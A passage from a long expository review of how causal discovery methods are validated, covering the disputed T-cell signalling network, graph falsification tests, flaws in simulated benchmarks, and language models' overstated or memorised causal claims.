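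Some of the disagreement concerns three molecules, PLC-γ, PIP2 and PIP3. According to *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025), researchers have different theories about whether these affect the rest of the network. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) notes that the biologists' network also appears to contain a loop among the three. If it does, no graph without loops can match it.

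The experiments are also less clean than they look. Mooij and Heskes explain that most of the chemicals change a molecule's activity rather than its amount in the cell, so they do not set a measured variable to a value as do(X = x) would. An earlier analysis by Eaton and Murphy concluded that most of the chemicals act on several molecules at once. Mooij and Heskes also found that 848 measurements of Raf and Mek under one chemical were identical to those under another, and reported this to the original team as an error.

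When Mooij and Heskes allowed loops, they found evidence of feedback between Mek and PKC, Mek and PKA, and Akt and Erk, and weaker evidence of a loop between PIP2 and PLC-γ. *backShift* (2015) used a different method and found a loop between PKC and Jnk, as well as the one between PIP2 and PLC-γ, which is the only loop found in both analyses.

Researchers know about these problems. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) still assumes no loops and no hidden common causes, despite the known feedback, so that its results can be compared with earlier ones. The error counts are sobering when compared with a blank graph, which scores one error for each arrow in the accepted network. The first row of the table comes from *Efficient Causal Structure Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration* (2026) and the second from *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders*.

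| Accepted network | Errors of a blank graph | Errors of four algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 17 arrows | 17 | DAG-GNN 15, GOLEM 16, GraN-DAG 16, SCORE 18 |
| 20 arrows | 20 | DCCD-CONF 18, DAG-GNN 19, DAGMA 21, NOTEARS 22 |

Three of the eight results are worse than a graph with no arrows. The 2026 study's add-on reduced GraN-DAG's errors to 12 by finding about five correct arrows and no wrong ones. That is useful to a biologist who wants a few reliable leads, but it leaves out most of the network.

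### Checking the independences a graph implies

Since true graphs are scarce, several groups have developed tests that don't need one. The simplest checks whether the data show each of the independences that a proposed graph implies. In any causal graph without loops or hidden common causes, each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, once its direct causes are held fixed.

It is hard to decide how many failures are too many. Eulig and colleagues tested accepted graphs for three real datasets, using independence tests set to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The T-cell graph failed 8% of its tests, a graph of response times in a cloud application made up of many small services failed 22%, and a graph relating features of cars to their fuel consumption failed 50%. Statisticians have proved that no independence test can keep its false alarm rate at 5% for every possible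 distribution, so even a perfect graph might fail more than 5% of its tests.

Eulig and colleagues' permutation test avoids this problem by comparing the graph with versions of itself in which the variables have swapped places. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs with no more failures than the original. It was 0.031 for the T-cell graph and about zero for the other two. Even the car graph, half of whose independences failed, did far better than its shuffled versions.

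Some graphs are too simple for this test. A chain of three variables, X → Y → Z, implies only that X and Z are independent once Y is held fixed. Two of the six ways to arrange the labels put Y in the middle and imply the same thing. A third of the shuffled graphs will therefore always tie with the original, so the p-value can't go below 1/3. Eulig and colleagues calculate this share first and treat a graph as testable only if it is small.

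The researchers also simulated a human expert who knows part of the true graph and guesses the rest. On the real datasets, the test typically rejected the expert's graph if the expert knew the connections among 80% of the variables or fewer, so the test is stricter than "better than random" might suggest.

A graph can pass this test by beating its shuffled versions and still have many wrong arrows. The test is also weaker for graphs that an algorithm has learned from the same data, because the algorithm may have chosen the graph to fit the independences that the test checks. Even so, on the T-cell data, the graphs from two well-known algorithms, NOTEARS and CAM, were not significantly better than random, while the graph from a third, LiNGAM, passed.

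### Checking whether an algorithm contradicts itself

In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) test the algorithm instead of the graph. They run it on different subsets of the variables and check whether the results could all come from one causal model.

In their example, running the PC algorithm on X, Y and Z₁ gives the result that X causes Y. Running it on X, Y and Z₂ gives the result that Y causes X, because Y and Z₂ happen to be independent, which violates faithfulness and leads the algorithm to classify X as a common effect of the two. At least one of these results must be wrong. Ordinary cross-validation, which leaves out rows of data, would not reveal the problem, because the independence would appear in every sample.

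Such a contradiction shows that the data violate one of the algorithm's assumptions or that the sample is too small. It doesn't show which graph is wrong, and the graph learned from all the variables could even be right by luck. An algorithm can also produce graphs that never contradict each other but don't determine the effect of any intervention. Faller and colleagues describe one that connects every pair of variables and adds a possible hidden common cause to each pair.

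To find out whether contradictions predict errors, Faller and colleagues simulated 100 datasets that met the assumptions of one algorithm, RCD. Graphs with more contradictions tended to have more wrong arrows, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for how densely connected the true graph was. When they used the contradictions to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they picked the better setting in 68% of datasets and the worse one in 28%.

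Every algorithm tested did poorly on the T-cell data compared with simulated data. Two of the four cases had medium to bad contradiction scores. The other two had good scores and also came closest to the accepted network. That is encouraging, but four cases are very few, and the accepted network is itself in doubt.

### Using rare events to reject a graph

Cloud services and factories occasionally produce values far outside their normal range, and how these outliers spread can help show what caused them. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, July 2026) uses this to test causal graphs, and the test can work with a single event. It relies on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. If one service is slightly slower than usual and another is slower than it has ever been, the first slowdown probably doesn't fully explain the second.

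The test begins with a proposed graph and a record of how the system normally behaves:

1. **Identify the root cause,** which is the part of the system that broke. The test leaves it out, and L variables remain.
2. **Score each remaining variable.** The score is −log of the probability of a value at least this extreme, given the values of the variable's direct causes in the proposed graph. A one-in-a-thousand value scores 6.9.
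3. **Add up the scores.** Call the total S.

If the graph is right, every part except the root cause is still working normally and merely responding to unusual inputs. The scores are then independent and average 1 each, and the total follows a known distribution. The p-value is

p = exp(−S) × (sum of Sˡ / l! for l from 0 to L − 1)

Suppose a system has four services and one is the root cause, so L = 3. If the other three score 9, 2 and 1, then S = 12. The sum is 1 + 12 + 144/2 = 85, and exp(−12) is about 0.000006, so p is about 0.0005. If the graph were correct, a total this high would occur about once in 2,000 events, so the analyst rejects the graph.

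A score of 9 could arise if a database failure slows down a web page, but the proposed graph has no arrow into the page. The delay then appears to have no cause. With an arrow from the database to the page, the delay would be an ordinary response to a slow database.

Orchard and colleagues offer other ways to combine the scores, including one that uses only the largest. For the scores 9, 2 and 1, it gives a p-value of about 0.0004, close to the sum's 0.0005. If all three scores were 4, the sum would still give 0.0005, but the largest score would give 0.054. The sum is better at detecting many moderate errors in a graph than the maximum, which suits a single large error.

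The p-value is valid only under certain conditions:

- The true graph has no loops or hidden common causes, and the variables are continuous.
- The analyst knows how each variable normally depends on its direct causes. This is hard to estimate when a variable has many of them.
- The analyst knows the root cause, or at least the maximum number of root causes. In the second case, the analyst computes a p-value for every possible set of that size and uses the largest.
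- The analyst did not select the event because it looked extreme in the same data. This could be awkward in practice, since engineers usually notice a failure because some measurement set off an alarm.

A simpler version compares how unusual each variable is on its own, without estimating how it depends on its causes. It further assumes that the graph contains at most one route between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and that an effect much more unusual than its cause is also improbable given that cause. The researchers call this second assumption score typicality and prove that it usually holds approximately.

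### Which errors the outlier test can find

The test can usually find an error only in a part of the graph that the event affected. It is sensitive to two kinds of mistake about variables downstream of the root cause. The graph may show such a variable with no causes, or only with causes that the event didn't reach. It may also have an arrow backwards, so that a variable's effect appears as its cause.

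Backwards arrows are also hard to detect when cause and effect are very strongly correlated. In a linear system with normal noise, an outlier's score at the effect is typically at most ρ² times its score at the cause, where ρ is the correlation between the two variables. With ρ = 0.8, an outlier that scores 10 at the cause typically scores at most about 6.4 at the effect. If the graph has the arrow backwards, a weaker outlier seems to have caused one at least 3.6 points stronger. With ρ = 0.99, the gap can be as small as 0.2, which is too small to show that the arrow is backwards.

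Orchard and colleagues ran simulations with 20 variables, 1,000 normal samples and one outlier. Their tests rejected fewer graphs as the graphs became more accurate. An alternative approach, which rejects any graph not equivalent to the one a discovery algorithm finds, rejected nearly every graph, including the true one.

They then tested a common assumption about cloud software. If service A calls service B, a slow B should slow down A, so engineers often reverse the arrows in the map of calls and treat the result as a causal graph. For one such application, the reversed map did better than random in every scenario of the permutation test. But a graph can be much better than random and still be wrong, and the outlier tests rejected this one more often than chance would explain. Under heavy traffic, they rejected it for almost every event.

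The results on real data come from the simpler version of the test, so a rejection could also mean that the data violate one of that version's extra assumptions. But the same tests rejected the graph of a laboratory device with well-understood physics no more often than expected by chance. This makes it less likely that they reject every real system.

### How simulated data misled the field

Most evidence that causal discovery works comes from simulations, in which researchers make up a graph, generate data from it and check whether an algorithm can recover the graph from the data. Algorithms such as NOTEARS seemed remarkably good by this measure. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) gives a simple explanation for their performance.

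In a simulated chain A → B → C, A has variance 1, and each later variable is 1.5 times the previous one plus noise with variance 1. The variance of B is then 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25, and that of C is 1.5² × 3.25 + 1 = 8.31. Variance increases along the arrows, so sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order without any causal reasoning.

Standard simulations share this pattern. Researchers commonly draw the strength of each arrow at random between 0.5 and 2, with either a positive or a negative sign. Two-thirds of such arrows are stronger than 1, which makes the effect's variance higher than the cause's, and noise raises it further. Reisach and colleagues define "varsortability" as the share of causal paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. It averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones.

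They then wrote a deliberately naive method that sorts the variables by variance and uses regression to decide which earlier variables each one depends on. The method matched the leading algorithms on the standard benchmarks.

The trick depends on the units of measurement. If someone records A in centimetres instead of metres, its variance rises from 1 to 10,000 and A moves to the end of the order, although the system has not changed. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS and a similar algorithm, GOLEM, could no longer recover the true graph or an equivalent one. Rescaling does not fully fix the benchmarks, though, because the covariances in the simulated data also contain a pattern that an algorithm could exploit.

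This may help explain why NOTEARS did so well in simulations but worse than an empty graph on the T-cell data. Faller and colleagues' self-consistency test might not catch the problem either. A method that sorts by variance puts any two variables in the same order whichever subset of variables it is run on, so its graphs never disagree about the direction of an arrow.

### The case for better simulations

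Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) defend simulations in *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*. They accept that current practice is poor because researchers choose simulations that suit their own methods, use very simple equations, and seldom test what happens when a method's assumptions fail. But real datasets with known answers are rare, and no real dataset can contain the answer to a counterfactual question. Simulations are also the only way to break one assumption at a time and measure how much worse a method performs.

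More realistic data are not always better. Poinsot and colleagues examined RealCause, a popular tool that fits a generative model to real data and produces artificial datasets with a chosen treatment effect. On one benchmark, its developers had reported an error of 0.17 for a true effect of 4.02. Across 100 versions of that benchmark, Poinsot and colleagues found an average error of 0.95 and a maximum of 9.45. They also found that the best causal method on one version could be among the worst on another.

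Their argument is convincing, within limits. Reisach and colleagues could diagnose the variance problem only because they knew the true graphs and could change the simulated data at will. But as Poinsot and colleagues acknowledge, a simulation contains only the difficulties its designers know how to model. Good results in a simulation show that a method works under those conditions. Someone still has to check whether conditions in the real system are similar.

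Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach (2026) apply the idea to individual studies in *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines*. In their system, ARA, language models plan a causal analysis and write the code for it. Before the code runs on real data, ARA generates artificial datasets to test it. The code should recover a known effect in the first dataset, where the analysis's assumptions hold, and raise a warning in up to three others that each violate an assumption.

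Girshovitz and colleagues tried ARA on 33 published research questions, each worded once precisely and once vaguely. For comparison, they asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models ARA uses, to write a single script for each.

| | ARA, precise | Single script, precise | ARA, vague | Single script, vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval on the wrong side of zero | 0 of 33 | 0 of 33 | 0 of 33 | 1 of 33 |
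| No confidence interval | 11 of 33 | 7 of 33 | 13 of 33 | 5 of 33 |

ARA's estimates were closer to the published ones for the precise questions (an average error of 30%, compared with 39%) but further from them for the vague ones. ARA cost about $12 per question, compared with 15 cents for the single script.

The difference of one wrong sign is far too small to show that ARA is safer. Some of its missing answers were software failures, but for others, ARA reported that the data lacked something the analysis needed, such as a variable to adjust for. A researcher would rather have a correct warning of this kind than an estimate stated with confidence, though Girshovitz and colleagues say that experts would still have to check the warnings. ARA also stops after 12 rounds of revision, so some of its final scripts had never passed its own tests.

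Running code on deliberately broken data tests whether the code can detect a problem, but not whether the real data have that problem. For instance, ARA could have checked that a script warns about a missing confounder in artificial data, but this would have revealed nothing about the confounders in a hospital's records.

### Testing arrows by intervention

An experiment can test an arrow directly. In Sachs and colleagues' graph, Erk affects Akt but not PKA, although Erk and PKA are correlated. None of the original chemicals had targeted Erk, so the researchers used small RNA molecules to suppress Erk1, one of the protein's two forms, and measured Akt and PKA. Akt activity fell (p = 0.00009) and PKA activity did not change detectably (p = 0.28), as the graph predicted. Suppressing the other form, Erk2, had no effect on Akt.

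This is much better evidence than a match with the literature, since the algorithm's prediction could easily have failed. But it supports only a small part of the graph. It also can't show whether Erk1 acts on Akt directly, or rule out feedback from Akt to Erk. Mooij and Heskes later found signs of such feedback.

Biologists can now run such tests on a large scale. They use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to reduce the activity of one chosen gene in each cell (a knockdown), then measure the activity of thousands of other genes in the same cell. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) used such data to build *CausalBench*, a benchmark with more than 200,000 measurements taken under interventions.

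CausalBench checks an algorithm's network against experimental data instead of an accepted network. If the algorithm draws an arrow from gene A to gene B, the benchmark compares B's activity in cells where A was knocked down with its activity in untreated cells. A large difference supports the arrow. The benchmark also estimates how many real effects the algorithm missed, since an algorithm could otherwise score well by drawing only the few arrows most likely to be correct.

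Chevalley and colleagues found that many methods could not handle so many genes. Methods that learned from the knockdowns did no better than those that used only untreated cells, which was surprising because interventional data should help and had helped in simulations. Entrants in a later public competition did better, so the poor results partly reflected the methods available at the time. The benchmark's comparison can confirm that gene A affects gene B but not that the effect is direct, because knocking down A changes B even if A acts only through a third gene.

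*Causal chambers as a real-world physical testbed for AI methodology* describes two computer-controlled devices built by Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2025), in which the direct links between parts are known from physics. One is a tunnel with a coloured light source, rotating polarising filters and light sensors. The other is a wind tunnel with fans and pressure sensors. The computer can set the lamp, filters or fans to any value and record what happens. Orchard and colleagues' laboratory data came from these devices.

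The chambers avoid the main weakness of the T-cell data, where the correct causal graph is uncertain, and the main weakness of simulations, where the data follow the designer's equations exactly. But they are far simpler than a cell, so success on a lamp and two filters is weak evidence that an algorithm will work on proteins. An algorithm that fails this simpler test is unlikely to be reliable for proteins.

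### Predicting the effects of changing genes

Many biologists want to know what will happen if they change a gene, and don't need the graph itself. Some researchers train deep networks to predict these effects directly. They first train several of these networks on measurements of millions of untreated cells, hoping that general knowledge of cells will help the networks predict the effects of interventions nobody has tried.

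Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) checked this in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, which compared seven deep models with very simple rules. One test used data from an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other pairs.

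The simple rule for pairs added the two single effects. If one gene raises a third gene's activity by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale and another raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts an increase of 1.5 for the two together. It needs no training on pairs, and by design it can't predict interactions between genes. None of the deep models beat it, so whatever they had learned about how genes interact did not make up for their other errors.

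The result depends partly on how researchers measure error. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025) argues that common measures barely distinguish a good prediction from one that ignores which gene was changed, and that deep models beat such uninformed predictions when the measure is better chosen. The two findings can both be right, because adding two measured effects is an informed prediction, and a model could beat an uninformed guess but still lose to addition. A harder test would score models only on gene pairs whose combined effect differs clearly from the sum, where addition is wrong by definition.

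## Language models: causal claims absorbed from text

The algorithms in the previous section search for causes in tables of measurements. Language models learn mostly from text, which includes people's claims about what causes what. Some researchers now ask language models which variables affect which, and use the answers as a starting point for a causal graph. The quality of those answers depends partly on the accuracy of the text, whose writers often claim more than their data support.

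### Causal language in published research

In the Nurses' Health Study, women who took oestrogen after the menopause had a lower risk of heart disease. Randomized trials later suggested a higher risk, except in younger women. Calvin Isch and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania use this case to introduce their August 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of how often social scientists invite readers to mistake correlation for causation.

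The study covered 194,631 articles that relied on cross-sectional data, meaning a single snapshot with no randomization or follow-up. It left out natural experiments and other designs that can support causal conclusions under stated assumptions. According to Silicon Canals, 46.3% of the articles used causal language about their own results in the title or abstract. The share stayed near 20% from 1980 to 2000 and passed 60% by 2024.

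The language model GPT-4o labelled a set of articles, and the researchers checked its labels against those of human experts. They then trained BERT, a smaller network, on the labels to classify the full collection. GPT-4o missed some causal statements that the experts caught, so the 46% figure may be slightly too low. There is also an error in the other direction, because two of the researchers read a sample from prestigious journals and found that only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional. Some of the rest may have had better grounds for their claims.

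Causal language appeared in 54.4% of abstracts from journals ranked above the median and 43.3% of those from journals ranked below it. By 2024 it appeared in 84% of business articles and 46% of sociology articles.

Scholars disagree about when causal language is legitimate. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) describes one camp that would reserve it for randomized trials and another that accepts it when researchers use rigorous causal inference methods. The causal language in the articles Isch and colleagues collected is hard to defend on either view, because data from a single point in time don't even show which variable changed first.

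Causal claims can also change strength when one document cites another. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* compared diabetes guidelines with the studies they cite. In 27.2% of the guideline statements, the strength of the causal claim did not match that of the cited study. The most common linking word was "associated" in the studies and "benefit" in the guidelines.

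Research on AI has a similar problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 185 claims about the inner workings of neural networks and found that 53.5% could be read as more strongly causal than the methods used could support. The paper attributes this to loose vocabulary. Researchers often write that a network "encodes" something when they have shown only that they can decode it from the network's internal values.

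### What readers and language models make of the claims

Isch and colleagues next recruited 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree. Most of them read one of 28 real abstracts in one of four versions, then summarised the study in their own words. The researchers gave the same material to GPT-4.1. The table shows the share of summaries that made a causal claim.

| Version of the abstract | Readers | GPT-4.1 |
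|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original, plus a note that the study cannot establish causation | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original, plus the note and critical comments labelled as AI feedback | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Rewritten without causal wording | 49.6% | 89.8% |

Rewriting the abstract helped readers most and GPT-4.1 least. The note alone made little difference to what readers wrote, and the drop from 71.3% to 64.2% could be due to chance. Readers who saw the note agreed less strongly that the study provided causal evidence, but on average they still agreed. The researchers warn against using these figures to rank people against machines, because the two experiments were about different questions.

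The last row matters most here because the rewritten abstracts made no causal claim, yet GPT-4.1 added one in nine out of ten summaries, and readers added one in half of theirs.

A follow-up tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 articles each. When asked for plain language or the findings' real-world significance, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. The study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*, adds that the models removed hedges and introduced causal claims where articles had described only associations. A prompt that asked for caution lowered the average rate of unhedged causal claims to 5.0%, though it did not help GPT-4.1. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* notes that, with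 suitable prompts, summaries can overstate causes less than the original abstracts do.

The wording of the prompt matters a good deal. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They measured a related fault, broad generalisation, such as turning "patients in this trial improved" into "the treatment helps patients". With a simple prompt, DeepSeek's summaries of medical abstracts contained such conclusions 26 percentage points more often than the abstracts did. When the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies, the gap rose to 67 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. A general request for accuracy therefore can't replace naming the specific error, and neither kind of prompt is safe to rely on without testing it on the model being used.

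### Tracing causal answers to the training text

Isch and colleagues varied the abstracts and the prompts but not the models' training text, so their study does not show that models overstate causes because they learned from articles that do. A model trained only on careful articles might make the same errors when asked for plain language, because "exercise improves mood" is simpler than "people who exercised more tended to report better moods". Testing whether the training text causes the errors requires examining that text or, better still, changing it.

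In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) counted how often statements of the form "A causes B" appeared in the public training text of two small language models, OLMo and BLOOM. Exact statements of correct causal relations were on average 12 times as common as statements of incorrect ones. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appeared 13,652 times in OLMo's training text, and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times.

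OLMo answered causal questions more accurately when the correct statement appeared more often in its training data. When one set of questions was grouped by that frequency, the correlation between frequency and accuracy across the groups was 0.85. Both models were also less confident in a correct relation when the reversed statement was relatively common.

These findings are observational, and they have an obvious confounder. Writers repeat well-established facts, and questions about such facts are probably also easier to answer because the text explains them in many different ways. Feng and colleagues therefore made up 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each one into ordinary documents between 0 and 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy again rose with the number of insertions, with a correlation of 0.97. Because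 the researchers chose how often each relation appeared, this experiment is much stronger evidence that repetition affects a model's causal answers.

A language model can also learn causal claims that appear nowhere in its training text. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, invented 100 events linked by a causal graph. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on sentences about when the events happened, then tested whether it identified the true cause. In the table, X is the cause and Y is the effect.

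| Sentences in the training text | Correct when the test says "X causes Y" | Correct when the test says "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The two training sentences mean the same thing, and so do the two test sentences. The model had learned only which name came first.

Mixing both word orders into as little as 10% of the training text made the model rely less on position. It then made a different mistake, treating whichever event happened earlier as the cause of the later one. The model learned little from sentences such as "if X had not happened, Y would not have happened", which do imply causation, and larger models did no better with them.

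Llama 2 dates from 2023, and real text is far more varied than sentences about numbered events. The experiment shows that word order can create false causal claims, but not how often this happens in current models. Neither experiment shows where the exaggerated summaries come from. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same articles, one with the original abstracts and one with the causal wording removed, and compare how they summarise new studies.

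If exaggerated summaries are posted online, later models may train on them, much as the agents described earlier acted on their own misleading records.

### Whether text can teach causal reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether a model trained on text can reason about causes. Fokoué uses the causal hierarchy to argue that it cannot, and attributes any appearance of causal reasoning to regularities in the training data.

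Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Causal Parrots* that those regularities come from causal facts stated in text, which contains such facts as well as descriptions of events. For example, whether the sentence "vaccination prevents measles" appears in a medical textbook depends on what trials of the vaccine found. A model that learns which words tend to follow which can therefore answer "Does vaccination prevent measles?" correctly by repeating what it has read. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models do this whenever they answer causal questions correctly. Their tests suggested that the models of the time were not very good even at repeating causal facts.

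This account undercuts the argument from the hierarchy, since the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't cover text that reports experiments. A narrower and more plausible limitation is that a model that repeats what it has read might fail on any system nobody has written about.

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) accepts that a language model has run no experiments, but argues that the patterns in scientific text track real causal structure because the writers understand that structure. This argument calls for caution because the patterns track what writers claim, and Isch and colleagues found that the claims went beyond the data in nearly half of the articles they examined.

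Another reply is that text can teach methods as well as facts. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), by Lampinen and colleagues, reports that systems trained only on records of others' behaviour can learn strategies for experimenting, especially when the records include explanations. Similarly, someone who had read thousands of laboratory notebooks might learn to change one thing at a time, and then apply that method to a machine that no notebook describes. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the information about the machine comes from the new experiment.

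Lampinen and colleagues worked in simplified settings. They do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they accept that confounding remains a problem for passive learners. Their result also applies only to systems that can act once they are in use, so a chatbot that answers from memory gets no benefit from knowing how to run an experiment.

### How researchers test causal reasoning

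Tests of causal reasoning are meant to distinguish working out an answer from remembering it. Two widely used tests, both by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, include all the necessary facts in each question.

Questions in Corr2Cause describe correlations and ask what follows from them. A typical question describes a closed system of three variables in which A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B, then asks whether A directly causes C. The answer is yes under the PC algorithm's usual assumptions, because this is the pattern that lets the algorithm determine which way the causal arrows point.

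CLadder supplies a causal graph and some probabilities, and asks yes-or-no questions from all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. An item of this type might say that the severity of an illness affects both who gets a drug and who recovers, and that half of all patients are severe cases. It would then give these figures:

| | Share who get the drug | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
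| Severe cases | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| Mild cases | 10% | 90% | 80% |

The drug helps in both groups, and giving it to everyone would result in a 65% recovery rate, compared with 55% if no one were treated. The raw data suggest that the drug wouldn't raise the recovery rate, because 45% of treated patients recover, compared with 75% of untreated patients.

The 17 models first tested on Corr2Cause did little better than guessing. Further training on similar questions raised their scores, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers changed the variable names or the wording. On CLadder, where guessing would get half the questions right, GPT-4 got about 62% right in 2023, or about 70% with a prompt that led it through the steps.

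Those scores are now out of date. They are also hard to interpret because CLadder requires calculation. A model can fail at the arithmetic rather than the causal reasoning, as Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*. The 2026 studies described below use different tasks and mostly small or older models, so their scores do not show the limit of what the strongest current models can do.

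### Telling reasoning from memory

A high score means little if the answers were in the training text, a problem known as contamination. Feng and colleagues cite two signs of it. Given part of a well-known collection of cause-and-effect pairs, GPT-4 could reproduce 61% of the rest. GPT-3 and GPT-4 also did worse on causal relations between events after January 2022 than on those between earlier events.

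One way to check whether a model has memorised a benchmark is to ask the model to reproduce it. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 models to list the variables in each of six published causal graphs, given only the graph's source and a description. Five models came close enough on AsiaM, a small medical graph, to raise suspicion that they had memorised it. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked for AsiaM's arrows as well, its answer needed only one correction. No model's answers raised suspicion on the other five graphs, although a model may recognise a graph that it can't reproduce.

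Another control is to use facts that contradict what the model has read. Yamin and colleagues used language models to generate roughly 2,500 short stories based on causal chains. In one, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes the character happier, which improves her thinking. According to the story, the job led to her happiness. GPT-4o did well on stories that agreed with common knowledge, but when a story contradicted it, the model often gave the answer that would usually be true instead of the one that followed from the story.

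GPT-4o also did worse when a story mentioned effects before causes, for example saying that a fundraiser was possible because of a wine tasting, which had resulted from an art exhibition. This resembles the position error that Joshi and colleagues produced in Llama 2. Ambiguous writing is unlikely to explain the drop, because graduate students recovered the right order in over 98% of the 150 stories they checked.

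The remedy that worked best was to have GPT-4o write out the causal graph of the whole story and then have a simple program read the answer off the graph. With this method, the order in which the story presented events no longer mattered. When GPT-4o instead answered the question itself, using both the story and its own graph, the improvement disappeared. The model could evidently extract the right structure but did not reliably use it when answering.

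### Confident errors about direct causes

Kumar and colleagues' main experiment tested the use of language models to draw causal graphs. For every ordered pair of variables in each of the six published graphs, they asked the models whether the first variable directly causes the second. The 12 models had between 4 billion and 72 billion parameters, and with five styles of prompt the experiment needed about 2.5 million questions.

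The models far too often labeled one variable a direct cause of another, and were most likely to make this mistake when the two were related in some other way. For example, in the graph viral exposure → infection → positive test, exposure affects the test result only through infection, so there should be no arrow directly from exposure to the test.

| True relation in the published graph | Models wrongly said "directly causes" | Wrong, with stated confidence of at least 80% |
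|---|---|---|
| Indirect cause | 40.0% | 32.3% |
| Cause and effect reversed | 36.0% | 30.4% |
| Any other pair without the arrow | 28.2% | 22.1% |

Because most pairs of variables have no arrow between them, error rates like these produce far more wrong arrows than correct ones. A graph with 20 variables and 30 arrows, for example, has 380 ordered pairs. A model that draws an arrow for 60% of the true pairs and 28% of the others will draw 18 correct arrows and 98 wrong ones. On the largest graph in the study, with 186 variables, fewer than 2% of the arrows the models drew were correct.

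*CLEAR-3K* (2025) found a related pattern when it tested whether models can tell if one statement explains another. Models were more likely to say yes when the two statements shared vocabulary. Larger models were more prone to this error, although they were also better at recognising real explanations.

Some of the apparent errors may be correct answers, because each published graph is one group's view of its subject and, like the T-cell network, may lack arrows that really exist. This explanation is less convincing for the reversed arrows, where the models' answers contradicted the graph. Asking about both directions in a single question raised the share of true arrows that Llama 3.3 70B found from 8% to 80%, but the model also added so many false ones that its graphs became less accurate overall.

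A researcher could not use the models' stated confidence to tell which answers to trust. Among the five larger models, its AUC was 0.448, where 0.5 is guessing, so the models were on average slightly more confident when they were wrong. Agreement between the answers to the five styles of prompt predicted correctness better, with an AUC of 0.772.

Kumar and colleagues report that the advantage of agreement is not statistically significant, but their test could not have shown significance with only six graphs. Even a method that wins on all six gets a p-value of 0.031, which rises to 0.19 after correcting for six comparisons. The more serious limitation is that most arrows were wrong even when the prompts agreed. Keeping only the arrows on which at least four of the five prompts agreed raised the share of correct arrows from 25% to 33%. The researchers recommend treating the answers as suggestions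 to check against other evidence. An analyst could, for instance, apply the independence tests described in the previous section to the suggested graph.

### Why the most common answer can be wrong

A popular method for improving language models' answers also relies on agreement, by asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make the answers worse when a causal question has several right answers.

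The earlier example of a drug that doctors gave mostly to patients with hypertension has this property, because an analyst can remove the confounding by adjusting for hypertension, for resistance to the disease, or for both. Suppose a model gives each of these three answers 20% of the time and says that no adjustment is necessary 40% of the time. It is right 60% of the time, but its most common answer is wrong, so asking it more times and taking the most common answer makes an error more likely.

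Vaidya and colleagues' alternative, CALVER, checks each answer instead of counting them. It works as follows:

1. **The model answers the question several times in a fixed format.** Each answer has six parts: the causal graph, the question, the proposed strategy, a record of the steps, the computed result and the final answer.
2. **A program checks each part and awards a point if it passes.** For an adjustment question, it deletes the arrows that leave the drug and tests whether the proposed variables block every remaining path between the drug and survival.
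3. **The program returns the answer with the most points,** or the earliest one if there is a tie. It never sees the official solution.

In the example, eight attempts would include at least one valid answer 99.9% of the time, and a perfect checker would find it.

CALVER selected a correct answer 42.1% of the time on a benchmark of questions with several valid answers. The best alternative reached 30.5%, among methods that included voting, a language model acting as judge and the model's own confidence. For one small model, CALVER's accuracy rose from 20.6% with one attempt to 57.9% with 32 attempts, while voting reached only 32.5%. When the researchers removed the causal check and scored only the format, accuracy fell to 23.5%.

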